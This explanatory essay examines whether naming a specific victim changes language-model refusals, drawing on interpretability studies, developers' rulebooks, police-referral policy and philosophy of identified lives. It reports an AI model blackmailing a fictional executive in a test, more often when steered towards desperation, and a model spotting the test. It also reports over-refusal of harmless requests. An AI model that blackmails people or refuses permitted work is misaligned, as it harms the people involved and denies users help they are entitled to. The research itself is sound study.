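Instructions to check the evidence or clarify the user's intent didn't improve *d′* either. It was 2.25 and 2.28 with those instructions, and 2.46 with instructions that stressed answering. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question as not refusing, so asking why the user wanted something harmful was scored as a miss. Tests of named victims would face the same problem, because a sensible reply to a suspicious request about Helen Marsh might be to ask how the user knows her.

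Some small cues seem to make refusals more selective. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes how the first words of an answer affect a base model's refusals. When the answer began with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike. When it began with a version of "Okay", the model refused more selectively, as related instruction-tuned models do. That opening may have helped because it also made the answers more like written reasoning. This is only an analogy, since a name appears in the request and not the answer, but it shows that a cue can improve a model's decisions without carrying information about the user.

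### Refusals inside the model

Refusal rates alone can't show why a name has an effect, so some researchers also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They average the activations for requests the model should refuse and subtract the average for requests it should answer, which gives a direction that tracks refusal. They can then steer the model by adding this direction to its activations or subtracting it. If steering changes how often the model refuses, the direction is part of what causes refusal.

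The two sets of requests have to be alike in other respects, or the direction will also reflect differences in topic and style. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, uses 64 pairs of requests that differ only in the action and its object, such as a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and one on drafting a weekly meal plan. With these pairs, the researchers found a direction for harm in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Adding it made the model refuse some harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model answer some harmful ones. Directions from unrelated sets of harmful and harmless requests had weaker effects.

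This experiment changed what the user wanted done but never a victim's name. The researchers did swap names in a separate set of factual questions, replacing a real person, place or book with a fictional one. This gave them a second direction, for questions that the model doesn't know enough to answer. The two directions overlapped slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.19, where 1 means identical and random directions usually score within about 0.02 of zero. Steering along one also affected the other kind of refusal. In one case, subtracting the harm direction made the model invent an actress for a film character it had previously failed to recognise.

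This overlap matters because models don't recognise most private people. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found separate internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in Google's Gemma 2 models, such as one that responded to the basketball player LeBron James and another that responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown. When they strengthened the signal for unfamiliar names, the smallest model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown people and things. Strengthening it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing the signal greatly reduced refusals.

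An unfamiliar name probably has a weaker effect in ordinary use than Ferrando and colleagues' intervention, which was about twice the usual size of the activations at those layers. They saw smaller effects in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, and they studied factual questions, not harmful requests. Still, a model might refuse a request about Helen Marsh partly because her name is unfamiliar. This is more likely if the request requires facts about her, as a damaging biography would, than if it is for an insult that would fit anyone. Testing a harmless request that requires the same facts would show how much of the refusal comes from unfamiliarity.

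### Signals of emotion

If the argument from vividness is right, naming a victim should restrain a model through something like sympathy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signals that represent emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, and used the average activations to find the direction in the model's activation space that represents that emotion. They stress that these signals don't imply that the model feels anything.

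The emotion signals respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When the researchers changed only the painkiller dose that a user claimed to have taken, the signals changed with the danger. A test of names could use the same method, replacing "someone" with "Helen Marsh" and measuring whether any emotion signal changes.

Steering along these directions had large effects in a variant of Anthropic's blackmail simulation, where the victim is an executive called Kyle who is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when the researchers steered it towards "desperate" and none when they steered it towards "calm". They used an early version because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.

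Sofroniew and colleagues didn't vary whether Kyle had a name, so the simulation can't show what naming him did. It does show that the same named victim can be fairly safe or in serious danger depending on the model's internal state. The effects of different emotions are hard to guess. Steering the model towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Moderate anger increased it, but stronger anger led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten Kyle with.

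Even if a name strengthened a signal such as "loving", the victim might not benefit. In conversations with users who held mistaken beliefs, steering towards "loving" made the model agree with them more. Helen Marsh isn't part of the conversation, so the extra warmth could go to the user who wants to humiliate her.

These signals can be active even when no victim is named. In one test, a user wanted a mobile game to hold the attention of young, poorer players who were spending heavily on games of chance. These players were statistical victims, described only by age, income and spending. The "angry" signal was active as the model reasoned about the harm to them, and the model refused.

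The emotions that users express can also affect refusals. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took requests from standard safety benchmarks and added a statement of the user's distress before each one, without changing the request. The table shows how often two small models failed to give a real answer to the harmless requests.

| Model | Without distress | With distress |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.4% |
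| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 22.9% |

The models answered almost none of the harmful requests in either condition, so Qwen's additional failures to answer harmless requests made it worse at telling the two kinds apart. The rates are consistent with a sample of 192 harmless requests. If that was the sample size, Llama failed to answer only six more of them and Qwen 33 more. Some of these failures were not refusals in the usual sense, because a model could offer comfort and ignore the question.

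Inside both models, distress moved harmless requests towards refusal and barely moved harmful ones. However, reversing this movement only reduced Qwen's failures from 22.9% to 18.8%, so most of the effect came from something else. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) may explain why, as it found that even five directions together didn't capture everything involved in general refusals. A name could therefore affect a model's answers without much change in the particular signal researchers are tracking.

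Miao and colleagues varied the user's distress, not the victim, but their design would work well for testing the effect of names. They measured activations and answers for the same pairs of requests, and they included harmless requests.

### Names in the training examples

A model might also react to names just because of where they appeared in its training. Xue, Qi and colleagues explain how this can happen with other harmless wording in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). For example, training a model to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video teaches it to avoid fraud, but can also teach it to associate refusal with the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video".

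In one experiment, researchers removed the harmful part of each request in a set of safety examples and kept everything else. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had lost its original tendency to refuse. The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before this training and 71.4% afterwards, although most of the weight in training was on ordinary helpful examples. It refused less often as the wording moved further from the original, down to 45.4% for the loosest version.

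The wording of refusals in the training data may also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the refusal statement in each training answer from the explanation that followed, and found that the statement was a significant cause of false refusals.

Neither study tested names, but a name could become a trigger in the same way. If many safety examples contain requests for abuse of a named private person, and few harmless examples mention one, the model may learn to treat the name itself as a warning sign. But the rest of its training data includes many names in letters, biographies and wedding speeches, which could lead the model to treat a name as a sign that a request is harmless.

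The model learns this likelihood ratio from training examples, not from real users. Suppose private names appear in 10% of the requests a model learns to refuse and 40% of those it learns to answer. The learned ratio is one quarter, so a name would make the model less likely to refuse, even if real malicious users supplied names three times as often as innocent ones.

Changing the training examples can weaken such links. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that closely matched the harmful ones in wording. Their Llama model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems after training with the general examples, but only 1% after training with the matched ones. With the matched examples, it still refused 56% of a harder set of harmless requests, and its compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The models in these experiments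 started with very little resistance to harmful requests, so training may have less extreme effects on commercial models.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Inferring the user's intent could explain why o4-mini and GPT-5 refused more often when a user singled out one customer to identify, since an analyst checking for fraud in general has less need to identify a particular person. It doesn't explain why Claude refused less often, though that difference was small. It also fits poorly with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, in which chatbots usually helped testers who had hinted at violence. Such hints are probably much better evidence of malice than a name, so a chatbot that overlooks them is unlikely to draw careful conclusions from a name.

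Learned association better explains the differences between groups that Khorramrouz and Levy found. Their requests were demeaning whichever group they targeted, so the user's intent was about equally clear each time. If safety training examples mention some groups much more than others, a model could learn to refuse mainly for those groups. This would also fit the finding that Llama usually agreed to rewrite an insulting text about one group to target a group it had refused to insult directly, because a request to edit a text looks different from a request to write one. But for the names of private individuals, learned association could lead to either more refusals or fewer, and a firm prediction would require counting the names in a developer's training data.

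The emotional explanation fits Raiyan's donation experiment, where a full story about a sick child raised gifts but her name and home town did not. If harmful requests work the same way, a name alone won't restrain a model much. Unfamiliarity may explain some refusals in Noels and colleagues' study of political figures, where models sometimes replied that they didn't know the person, but it can't explain refusals about famous people.

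None of these explanations easily accounts for Yildirim's finding that a dull biography of the user increased refusals. The biography contained no victim, no strong emotion and no sign of malice. The finding fits a general shift towards caution, but that only describes the result and doesn't explain it.

Matched prompts would help to separate the explanations. One version would identify the victim without a name, as "the choir's new tenor", and another would name only the sender. If a model refuses because the user has chosen a particular victim, refusals should stay high in the first version and fall in the second. If any personal name is enough to trigger refusals, the reverse should happen.

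## What do developers' rules say about specific targets?

Developers may have intended some of a name's effect on a model, because they write down how their models should behave and use these documents in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and judgement that Anthropic wants Claude models to have. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. Neither company treats target specificity as a separate test. They mention particular people mainly when discussing privacy, defamation and users who reveal that they want to hurt someone.

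### A knife and a sister

Askell and colleagues say Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user asks, but should refuse if the user adds "so that I can kill my sister". Claude can still respond to the threat itself. It may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking. That permission would matter in cases like the attack-planning test, where ordinary questions followed hints of violence.

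The added words introduce both a purpose and a victim, so the example alone can't show which one justifies the refusal. Separating the two requires more versions of the question. The first two answers in the table come from the constitution, and the rest are inferences from its other passages.

| Why the user wants to whittle a knife | Harmful purpose stated | Particular person mentioned | Should Claude help? |
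|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | No | No | Yes |
| To kill my sister | Yes | Yes | No |
| To kill someone | Yes | No | No |
| To give my sister a present | No | Yes | Yes |
| No reason given, but my sister gets home at six | No | Yes | Unclear |

Whether Claude should help depends almost entirely on the user's purpose. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to assist anyone who has "clearly displayed an intention to harm others", and a user who says they want to kill "someone" has displayed that intention without identifying a victim. They also warn against judging a request harmful because of "superficial features", which would include the mere mention of a sister.

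The victim could still matter when the purpose is unclear, as in the last row. That user gives a person and a time but no motive, and might be planning either a surprise or an attack. Claude is supposed to look for the most plausible interpretation, and the constitution has no specific rule for such a case. A real-sounding victim can also make a stated threat more believable, whereas someone who says they want to kill a vampire is probably writing a story.

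Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Anthropic's knife example has the same weakness, because a model could learn from it to react to threats, to mentions of relatives, or to both.

The danger of the information also can't justify the refusal, since instructions for whittling are easy to find. Askell and colleagues list the availability of information among the things Claude should weigh, but they think Claude should hesitate to give detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home even if the user could find them elsewhere, because handing them over freely would be out of character. On this view, a user's clear wish to harm someone can justify a refusal even if refusing doesn't protect anyone.

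### A thousand people asking the same thing

Most users don't state their intentions, so Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, most of the senders are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude should tell them what not to mix. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer.

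The exercise has a simple mathematical form, although the constitution doesn't give one. Let *p* be the share of senders who are malicious, *B* the benefit of an answer to each innocent sender and *H* the harm that each malicious sender would do with it. Answering does more good than harm if

*H* ÷ *B* < (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

In the invented example of requests to find someone's home, there were 98 innocent users for each malicious one when the request didn't name a private person, and about 16 when it did. A model should therefore answer a request without a name unless a malicious user would do more than 98 times as much harm as an innocent user would gain. With a name, the limit falls to about 16 times. A name can also increase the harm a malicious user would do (*H*), because an answer about Helen Marsh's house is more useful to a stalker than general advice on finding people.

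The constitution's two questions about chemicals differ in how specific they are about the method, not in the target. Its list of factors that make a harm weightier includes probability, severity, reversibility and the number of people affected, but not whether the victim is identified. Askell and colleagues regard widespread harms as generally worse than contained ones. That would make Claude more careful about an attack on the whole choir than one on Helen Marsh, unless concentrating the abuse on her made it much more severe. Similarly, Martorell and colleagues found that models refused power grabs against a society more often than those against an individual.

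Whether the target is a real person matters more directly when the harm depends on it. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to help make "defamatory claims about real people", and they include individual privacy among the values it has to weigh. They reserve absolute prohibitions for things like bioweapons and child sexual abuse material, and leave harassment of a single adult to Claude's judgement.

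### OpenAI's limits on exposing people

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users cannot override root-level instructions, but many others are defaults that people can change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version published a year before the reorganisation, uses a request for "help in harming another person" as an example of how helpfulness can conflict with minimising harm.

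That version also sets out red lines, which Mowshowitz found unchanged after comparing the reorganised text with the one it replaced. They forbid using OpenAI's models for violence, and the examples are mostly large-scale crimes such as genocide but also include torture. They also commit the company to protecting privacy and rule out manipulation whether "targeted or scaled". A propagandist who describes the intended readers in detail should therefore get no more help than one who addresses everybody, but most models in the disinformation experiments gave more help when the readers were described in detail.

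The new version puts more emphasis on privacy. In 2025, OpenAI described root-level rules as mainly preventing catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the ranking of instructions. Mowshowitz reports that the description now stresses "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" and plays down physical harm. Mowshowitz considers this a bad change, though most of the elements appear in both versions.

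Private information is always about someone, so a rule against exposing it applies most clearly when the target is specific. A model can explain what a public register contains without exposing anyone, but giving out Helen Marsh's home address would expose her. The kind of information also matters. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed a model to give out a public official's office phone number but not their personal one.

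Mowshowitz also quotes a new rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. This could restrain a model that suspects "Bob" or "Marcus" is fictional. But the rule mentions only side effects, which Mowshowitz finds odd, and shocking Bob is the direct effect of pressing the button.

Another passage concerns a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that risk, but should not make the decision for the user based on its own prediction. If the email is to a named person such as Helen Marsh, this passage covers only the sender's regret, and any protection for Helen has to come from the separate instruction to minimise harm.

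In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the company keeps firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

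Developers also have usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model and can be enforced by closing accounts. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid threats, harassment, defamation and compiling sensitive information about people without their authorisation. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbids coordinating the harassment of an individual or group, and Google's December 2024 policy forbids harassment and tracking people without their consent. None of these bans on harassment depends on whether the customer names the victim.

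### How much do the rules settle?

Rules this general leave a lot to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined how much models differ when principles conflict. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had other models write requests that put each pair in conflict. In one, a user needs a paragraph that promises a board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

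Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 to 6 for how strongly an answer favoured each value, then scored the answers with it. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues looked separately at five OpenAI models, which share one set of rules, the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with it, and the majority verdict counted. The table covers 1,000 scenarios of each type and counts "ambiguous" verdicts as failures.

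| Scenarios | All five models complied | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five models give varied answers and all fail, the rules are probably at fault, because no available answer satisfies them. They did find principles that contradict each other in these cases. But the models might also share a flaw from training, or a hard question could cause both the disagreement and the mistakes.

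The judges' disagreements are better evidence that the rules are vague, because each judge had the full text to consult. Pairs of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and agreement across all of them was moderate (a kappa of 0.42). Much of the disagreement arose because they interpreted the same principles differently.

Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to be difficult and did not vary the victims, so their rates don't describe ordinary use or the effect of a name. But the same method could compare named and unnamed targets. Judges could read matched requests, such as one for a harsh but honest review of "a local tenor" and one for the same review of Helen Marsh's singing, and decide whether the rules allow each. If they disagreed more often about the review of Helen, the rules would be less clear about named targets than unnamed ones.

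### When does a company alert the police?

A chatbot's refusal doesn't protect a victim from a user who goes ahead anyway. The company can also report the user to the police, which is a separate decision with a higher threshold than refusing.

The attack at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia on 10 February 2026 killed eight people, including an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27 others (Government of British Columbia, 2026). OpenAI had banned an account associated with the attacker in June 2025, after automated tools and human investigators flagged it. CKOM, a Canadian news outlet, reports that the company did not alert police at the time because it could not identify credible or imminent planning. Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*).

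*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, quotes OpenAI's rule as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson also says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police.

The quoted rule doesn't require an identified victim, since "others" could be any pupils at a school. But OpenAI's reviewers may have looked for one in practice. In a letter to the Canadian government, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company said it had made its referral criteria "more flexible" because a user might not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that the lack of such details had counted against a referral. A referral is now possible without them, though they can presumably still support one. OpenAI said that under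 the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned in June.

The company had changed the criteria "several months ago", according to its vice-president Ann O'Leary in Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The letter came only a few weeks after the attack, so the new criteria probably predated the attack. If so, they still came too late for this account, because a looser rule doesn't affect closed cases unless someone reopens them.

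An invented example shows why a company might want to see a target, means and timing before reporting a user to the police. Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's 500 million users is planning an attack, and a screening system flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 450 planners and about 500,000 other people, or roughly 1,100 others for each planner. Now suppose that 40% of the flagged planners have given all three details, compared with 1% of the others. If reviewers refer only those users, the police will hear about 180 planners and 5,000 others, or about 28 others for each planner. The company will not have reported the remaining 270 planners it flagged.

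False alarms can also do harm. Edelson notes OpenAI's concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. A mistaken refusal usually does less harm, because the user only goes without an answer.

### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced a similar decision for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

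In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists whose patients pose a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court considered a county's release of a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, but not which one. Within a day, he killed a boy who, in the terms used for donations, had been a statistical victim until the attack. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because the threat was to the public in general.

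These cases support the idea that identifying a victim matters more than naming one, and they suggest this is because someone can warn or guard an identified victim. They don't support treating threats against unidentified people as less dangerous, since the boy in Alameda was in as much danger as Tarasoff.

The comparison with chatbots fails in several ways. A therapist has met the patient, knows their real name and can ask what they meant, while a chatbot company may have little more than an email address and a conversation that could be fiction. "My sister" might be enough for a therapist to find the victim but not for the company, and even a full name like Helen Marsh may belong to dozens of people. A rule based on identifiable victims would also fit a school shooting poorly, because it is doubtful that every pupil in a building counts as identifiable. Finally, the California law limits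 when people can sue therapists, so it is a poor guide to everything a cautious company ought to do.

### What threat assessors look for

Threat assessors, who advise schools and police on which threats to take seriously, pay more attention to detail. *The School Shooter* (O'Toole, 2000), an FBI guide, treats a threat as more serious if it contains specific and plausible details, such as the victim's identity, the motive, the weapon, the time and place, and any preparations. The details have to make sense together. O'Toole's example of an implausible threat is a student's promise to set off hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the school auditorium at lunchtime.

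This approach supports treating a named target as one piece of evidence among several. Helen Marsh's name alone means little, but her name with a weapon, a time and signs of preparation would be alarming. The approach also gives a chatbot a reason to check plausibility instead of reacting to the mere presence of detail.

Missing details are much less informative. In the invented screening example, planners are 40 times as likely as other flagged users to give a target, means and timing, so finding all three multiplies the odds of an attack by 40. Not finding all three multiplies the odds by only about 0.6 (60% ÷ 99%). Real attackers often give no direct warning. In a 2002 report on 37 school attacks, the US Secret Service and Department of Education found that attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand in only 17% of the attacks, but in 81%, at least one other person had known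 something about the attacker's idea or plan.

Human assessors can fill the gaps by interviewing the person, their family and their teachers, but a chatbot has only the conversation. Chatbot users also ask for information they don't yet have, unlike someone making a threat, who chooses what to reveal. A user who asks where a politician will be on Friday, for example, hasn't named a place because they are trying to find one.

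## What should training make of specificity?

Developers leave most requests with a named target to the model's judgement, which they shape through training. Few people would object to a model taking the name into account, since it can be a sign of malice and can make an answer more useful to someone malicious.

A name could also give the victim extra moral weight. A model that worked this way would try harder to protect Helen than to protect an unknown person from the same harm at the same risk. Philosophers disagree about whether identified victims deserve this. Developers need to separate this extra weight from the name's use as evidence of danger, because a model could otherwise count the name twice.

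### Do identified victims deserve special concern?

The philosophical debate covers harm as well as aid. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes a greater inclination "to assist (and avoid harming)" people identified as being at high risk. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) rejects all the main arguments that this inclination is justified.

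The case for equal concern is that a death is just as bad whether or not anyone knew beforehand who would die. Żuradzki cites Brock and Wikler, who took this view in a debate over AIDS funding in Africa. Some participants argued that a limited budget would save more lives if spent on prevention instead of treatment. Brock and Wikler held that lives saved "all have the same equal worth", even though the patients are identified and the people prevention would save are not.

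Similarly, according to *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007), learning how a risk differs between people doesn't change society's total expected welfare, though it can change the total that individuals would pay to avoid the risk. Favouring identified people can also lead to more deaths. Ritov and Garcia (2022) warn that people who know patients' names may allocate scarce medical care less efficiently. They recommend setting allocation priorities and leaving the decisions to people not involved in the patients' care.

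Johann Frick defends special concern using contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. Żuradzki illustrates the argument with a million children who will all die of a virus unless vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other causes no paralysis but has a 0.1% chance of failing for each child, so about 1,000 will die. On Frick's view, doctors should use the second vaccine, because any child could reasonably accept a tiny risk of death to avoid certain paralysis. But if doctors already know which 1,000 children it will fail, those children have a much stronger complaint, and doctors should use the first.

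Żuradzki replies by imagining that the second vaccine fails in children with a rare gene that nobody has tested for. The right choice would then depend on whether the test was cheap and simple, and it seems odd for a thousand lives to depend on that. Knowing who the victims are may also mean only having their ID numbers. Tomi Francis objects that views like Frick's give identified victims implausibly high priority, though Frick accepts that saving enough additional people can outweigh an identified person's claim.

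Another defence appeals to fairness. On Żuradzki's account, Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, argued that it matters morally when risk is concentrated on one person. Suppose Alice will certainly die without help, one of her four friends will too, and we can save only one of the two. Each friend already has a 75% chance of surviving, so Alice seems to have the stronger claim. Caspar Hare objected that what matters is living, and that someone who dies is hardly better off for having had a good chance. Żuradzki adds a case where all five people will die unless we act, and we can save either Anthony or one of the other four, chosen at random. Spreading the chances fairly would then mean saving one of the four, so the argument would favour a statistical victim over an identified one.

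Hare offers another defence, that doing something very good for one person is better than doing something slightly good for each of several people. But he also thinks we have a stronger obligation to save two statistical people than one identified person, so his argument supports favouring the identified person only when the options are otherwise about equally good.

*Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* gives a more general reason. Stefánsson argues that improving a poor chance of survival is worth more, morally, than improving a good one by the same amount, just as a first pair of shoes is worth more to someone than a fourth. In the paper's example, mine owners can either rescue one trapped miner or reduce the risk of death for 100 others by about one percentage point each. Either choice saves about one life on average.

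Stefánsson doesn't commit to a formula, but a simple one shows how the argument works. Suppose the moral value of a chance is its square root, and the safety measures raise each miner's chance of survival from 98% to 99%. Rescuing the trapped miner raises the total value by 1. The safety measures add about 0.005 per miner, or 0.5 for 100 miners, so the rescue is worth twice as much. If the same measures protected 200 miners, the two options would be about equal. Stefánsson also accepts that other moral considerations can outweigh this one.

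Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, discusses causing harm, which is closer than rescue to the choices a chatbot faces. In the paper's example, you must either point a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger, or destroy a sealed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either act has a one-in-six chance of killing someone. Zameska argues that contractualists should destroy the box, because they owe a justification to the person facing the gun but may owe none to anyone in the box.

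One objection is that the same reasoning seems to permit destroying a box that might contain 100 people in order to spare one person a one-in-six risk of death. Zameska accepts that this seems extremely implausible, but attributes it to contractualism's general rule against adding up different people's claims. The argument also gives limited support to favouring named victims of chatbot users. If a fraudster targets a town, the residents are as real as Helen Marsh, even though nobody knows which of them will lose money. "Bob" in a simulated shock experiment is closer to the person in the box, who may not exist.

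Most of these arguments concern a forced choice between victims, which a chatbot seldom faces. It can refuse to help one user attack Helen and also refuse to help another attack a stranger. Refusing mainly hurts innocent users who wanted the same help. Giving Helen extra moral weight would therefore mean turning away more innocent users to protect her than to protect a stranger from an equal danger, and none of the arguments gives a good reason for that. It is safer to train models to treat a name as evidence and give every potential victim equal weight.

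### An expected-harm calculation

Equal weight doesn't mean treating every request the same. One way to compare requests is to estimate how many victims each would produce on average:

*expected victims* = *chance of malice* × *chance that help harms each person exposed* × *number of people exposed*

The table compares two invented requests. The first asks for Helen Marsh's home address, and its chance of malice is the unrounded version of the earlier invented figure for requests that name a private person. The second names nobody and asks for a convincing message from a bank, which a fraudster could send to 1,000 people.

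| | Names one person | Names nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of malice | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| Chance that help harms each person exposed | 10% | 1% |
| People exposed | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected victims | 0.0058 | 0.05 |

The request without a name is over eight times as harmful because it exposes many more people, even though its user is much less likely to be malicious and each person exposed is much less likely to suffer harm. If the fraudster could reach only 116 people, the two requests would be equally harmful.

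This assumes that each victim suffers equally. Being stalked may be far worse than losing £50 to a fraudster, and if it is more than 8.6 times as bad, the request for Helen's address is worse. A model could reach that conclusion from the severity of the harm alone, without any special concern for identified victims. If the harms were equally serious, it would have to give harm to Helen more than 8.6 times the weight of the same harm to a stranger.

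The philosophical theories disagree about this case less than one might expect. Helen faces a 0.58% risk and each potential fraud victim a 0.005% risk, so a rule that considered only the strongest individual claim would put her first. Frick's full view lets the number of people at risk outweigh that claim. Stefánsson's argument covers survival and comparably serious goods. If both harms are fatal and everyone would otherwise be safe, the square-root formula still makes the request without a name about 8.6 times worse than the one naming Helen. The formula strongly favours people whose chances are already poor, but here everyone starts out safe and faces only a small added risk.

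The model also has to weigh these harms against what innocent users would gain. For the address, answering does more good than harm if each innocent user gains more than about 1/160 of what a victim would lose. For the bank message, the threshold is about 1/20. A model can only estimate these numbers roughly, but even that would make it consider how many people an answer could hurt, which it might overlook if it reacted only to names.

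### Objections to treating names as a warning

The most practical objection is that malicious users can leave the name out. Someone can ask for a threatening letter to "my neighbour" and add "Helen Marsh" afterwards. If enough malicious users did this, names would also become weaker evidence of malice. In the earlier invented example, names appeared in 60% of malicious requests and 20% of innocent ones. If the first figure fell to 20%, a name would no longer be evidence of malice, and at 10% it would be evidence of innocence.

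This objection is right about texts that users can easily edit. A model should refuse to write the threatening letter with or without a name, because otherwise users will just learn to write "my neighbour" instead. The objection is much weaker when the user needs facts about a particular person. A user can't get Helen's address, or a smear based on her real past, without identifying her somehow. Names are most useful as a warning sign in these cases. Developers would still have to keep checking how often malicious users include names, since users will adapt.

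Another objection is that some people have to use names for good reasons. A reporter investigating a company director can't avoid naming the director. Someone applying for a court order against an abusive former partner may be angry, and may have to give the partner's name and address and describe threats in detail. A model that treats names, addresses, violence and hostility as warning signs could refuse to help the person who needs protection.

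The best approach is to consider what the answer would allow the user to do. A clear statement for a court, or a list of questions for the director, gives little help to someone who wants to hurt the person named. Finding the person's address is riskier, because an abuser can claim to be the victim in order to find a partner who has fled, and a chatbot can't check. It could write the court statement but refer the user to the court or a support organisation for help finding an address. This would inconvenience some genuine victims, especially those without a lawyer, but wrongly revealing an address could get someone killed.

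A third worry is that models may protect some people better than others. They already refuse demeaning requests more often for some groups than for others, and they answer questions about famous people more accurately than questions about private ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refuse*, asked Llama 3 8B about 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages. It answered at least 80% of the questions correctly for 466 of them. Those 466 people's pages averaged about 68,600 monthly views, compared with 36,800 for the others. A safeguard that depends on recognising a name would therefore tend to miss private individuals.

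Developers can partly correct this by testing the same requests with many different names and training the model until its responses differ less. They can also have it treat an unfamiliar name as a real private person's unless the context suggests otherwise. This would sometimes be wrong, as when a novelist invents a character, and it could increase the existing tendency to decline questions about unfamiliar names. For facts that a model memorised in training, famous people may need more protection, because the model can reveal more about them. But a chatbot with web access can also find information about people who were not in its training data.

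### Training on matched examples

Developers can use matched prompts for training as well as testing. They would write each request with and without a name, decide on the right response to both versions, and train the model on the pairs. The table shows three pairs.

| Request | Without a name | With "Helen Marsh" |
|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday message | Write it | Write it |
| Write a threat | Refuse | Refuse |
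| Explain how to find someone's home | Explain public records and other lawful routes | Explain the same routes, but don't look up her address |

The model would learn from the first two rows that a name alone shouldn't change its decision, and from the last row that a name matters when the answer could expose a particular person. The examples should include hundreds of names from different countries, so that the model can't just learn how to respond to "Helen Marsh". The developer should also keep some names out of training and test whether the model treats them the same way.

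If names appear mostly in training examples that call for refusal, the model could learn to refuse whenever it sees a name. If the name never changes the right response, the model may instead learn to ignore names, even when someone asks for a person's private address.

The evidence on pairs like these comes from changing the requested act instead of the name. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 safety examples and found that models trained on them refused too many harmless requests. They then had GPT-4o write harmless lookalikes of the harmful requests. For example, a request for help sending a boss a link to a virus became one for help sending the boss a link to security tips.

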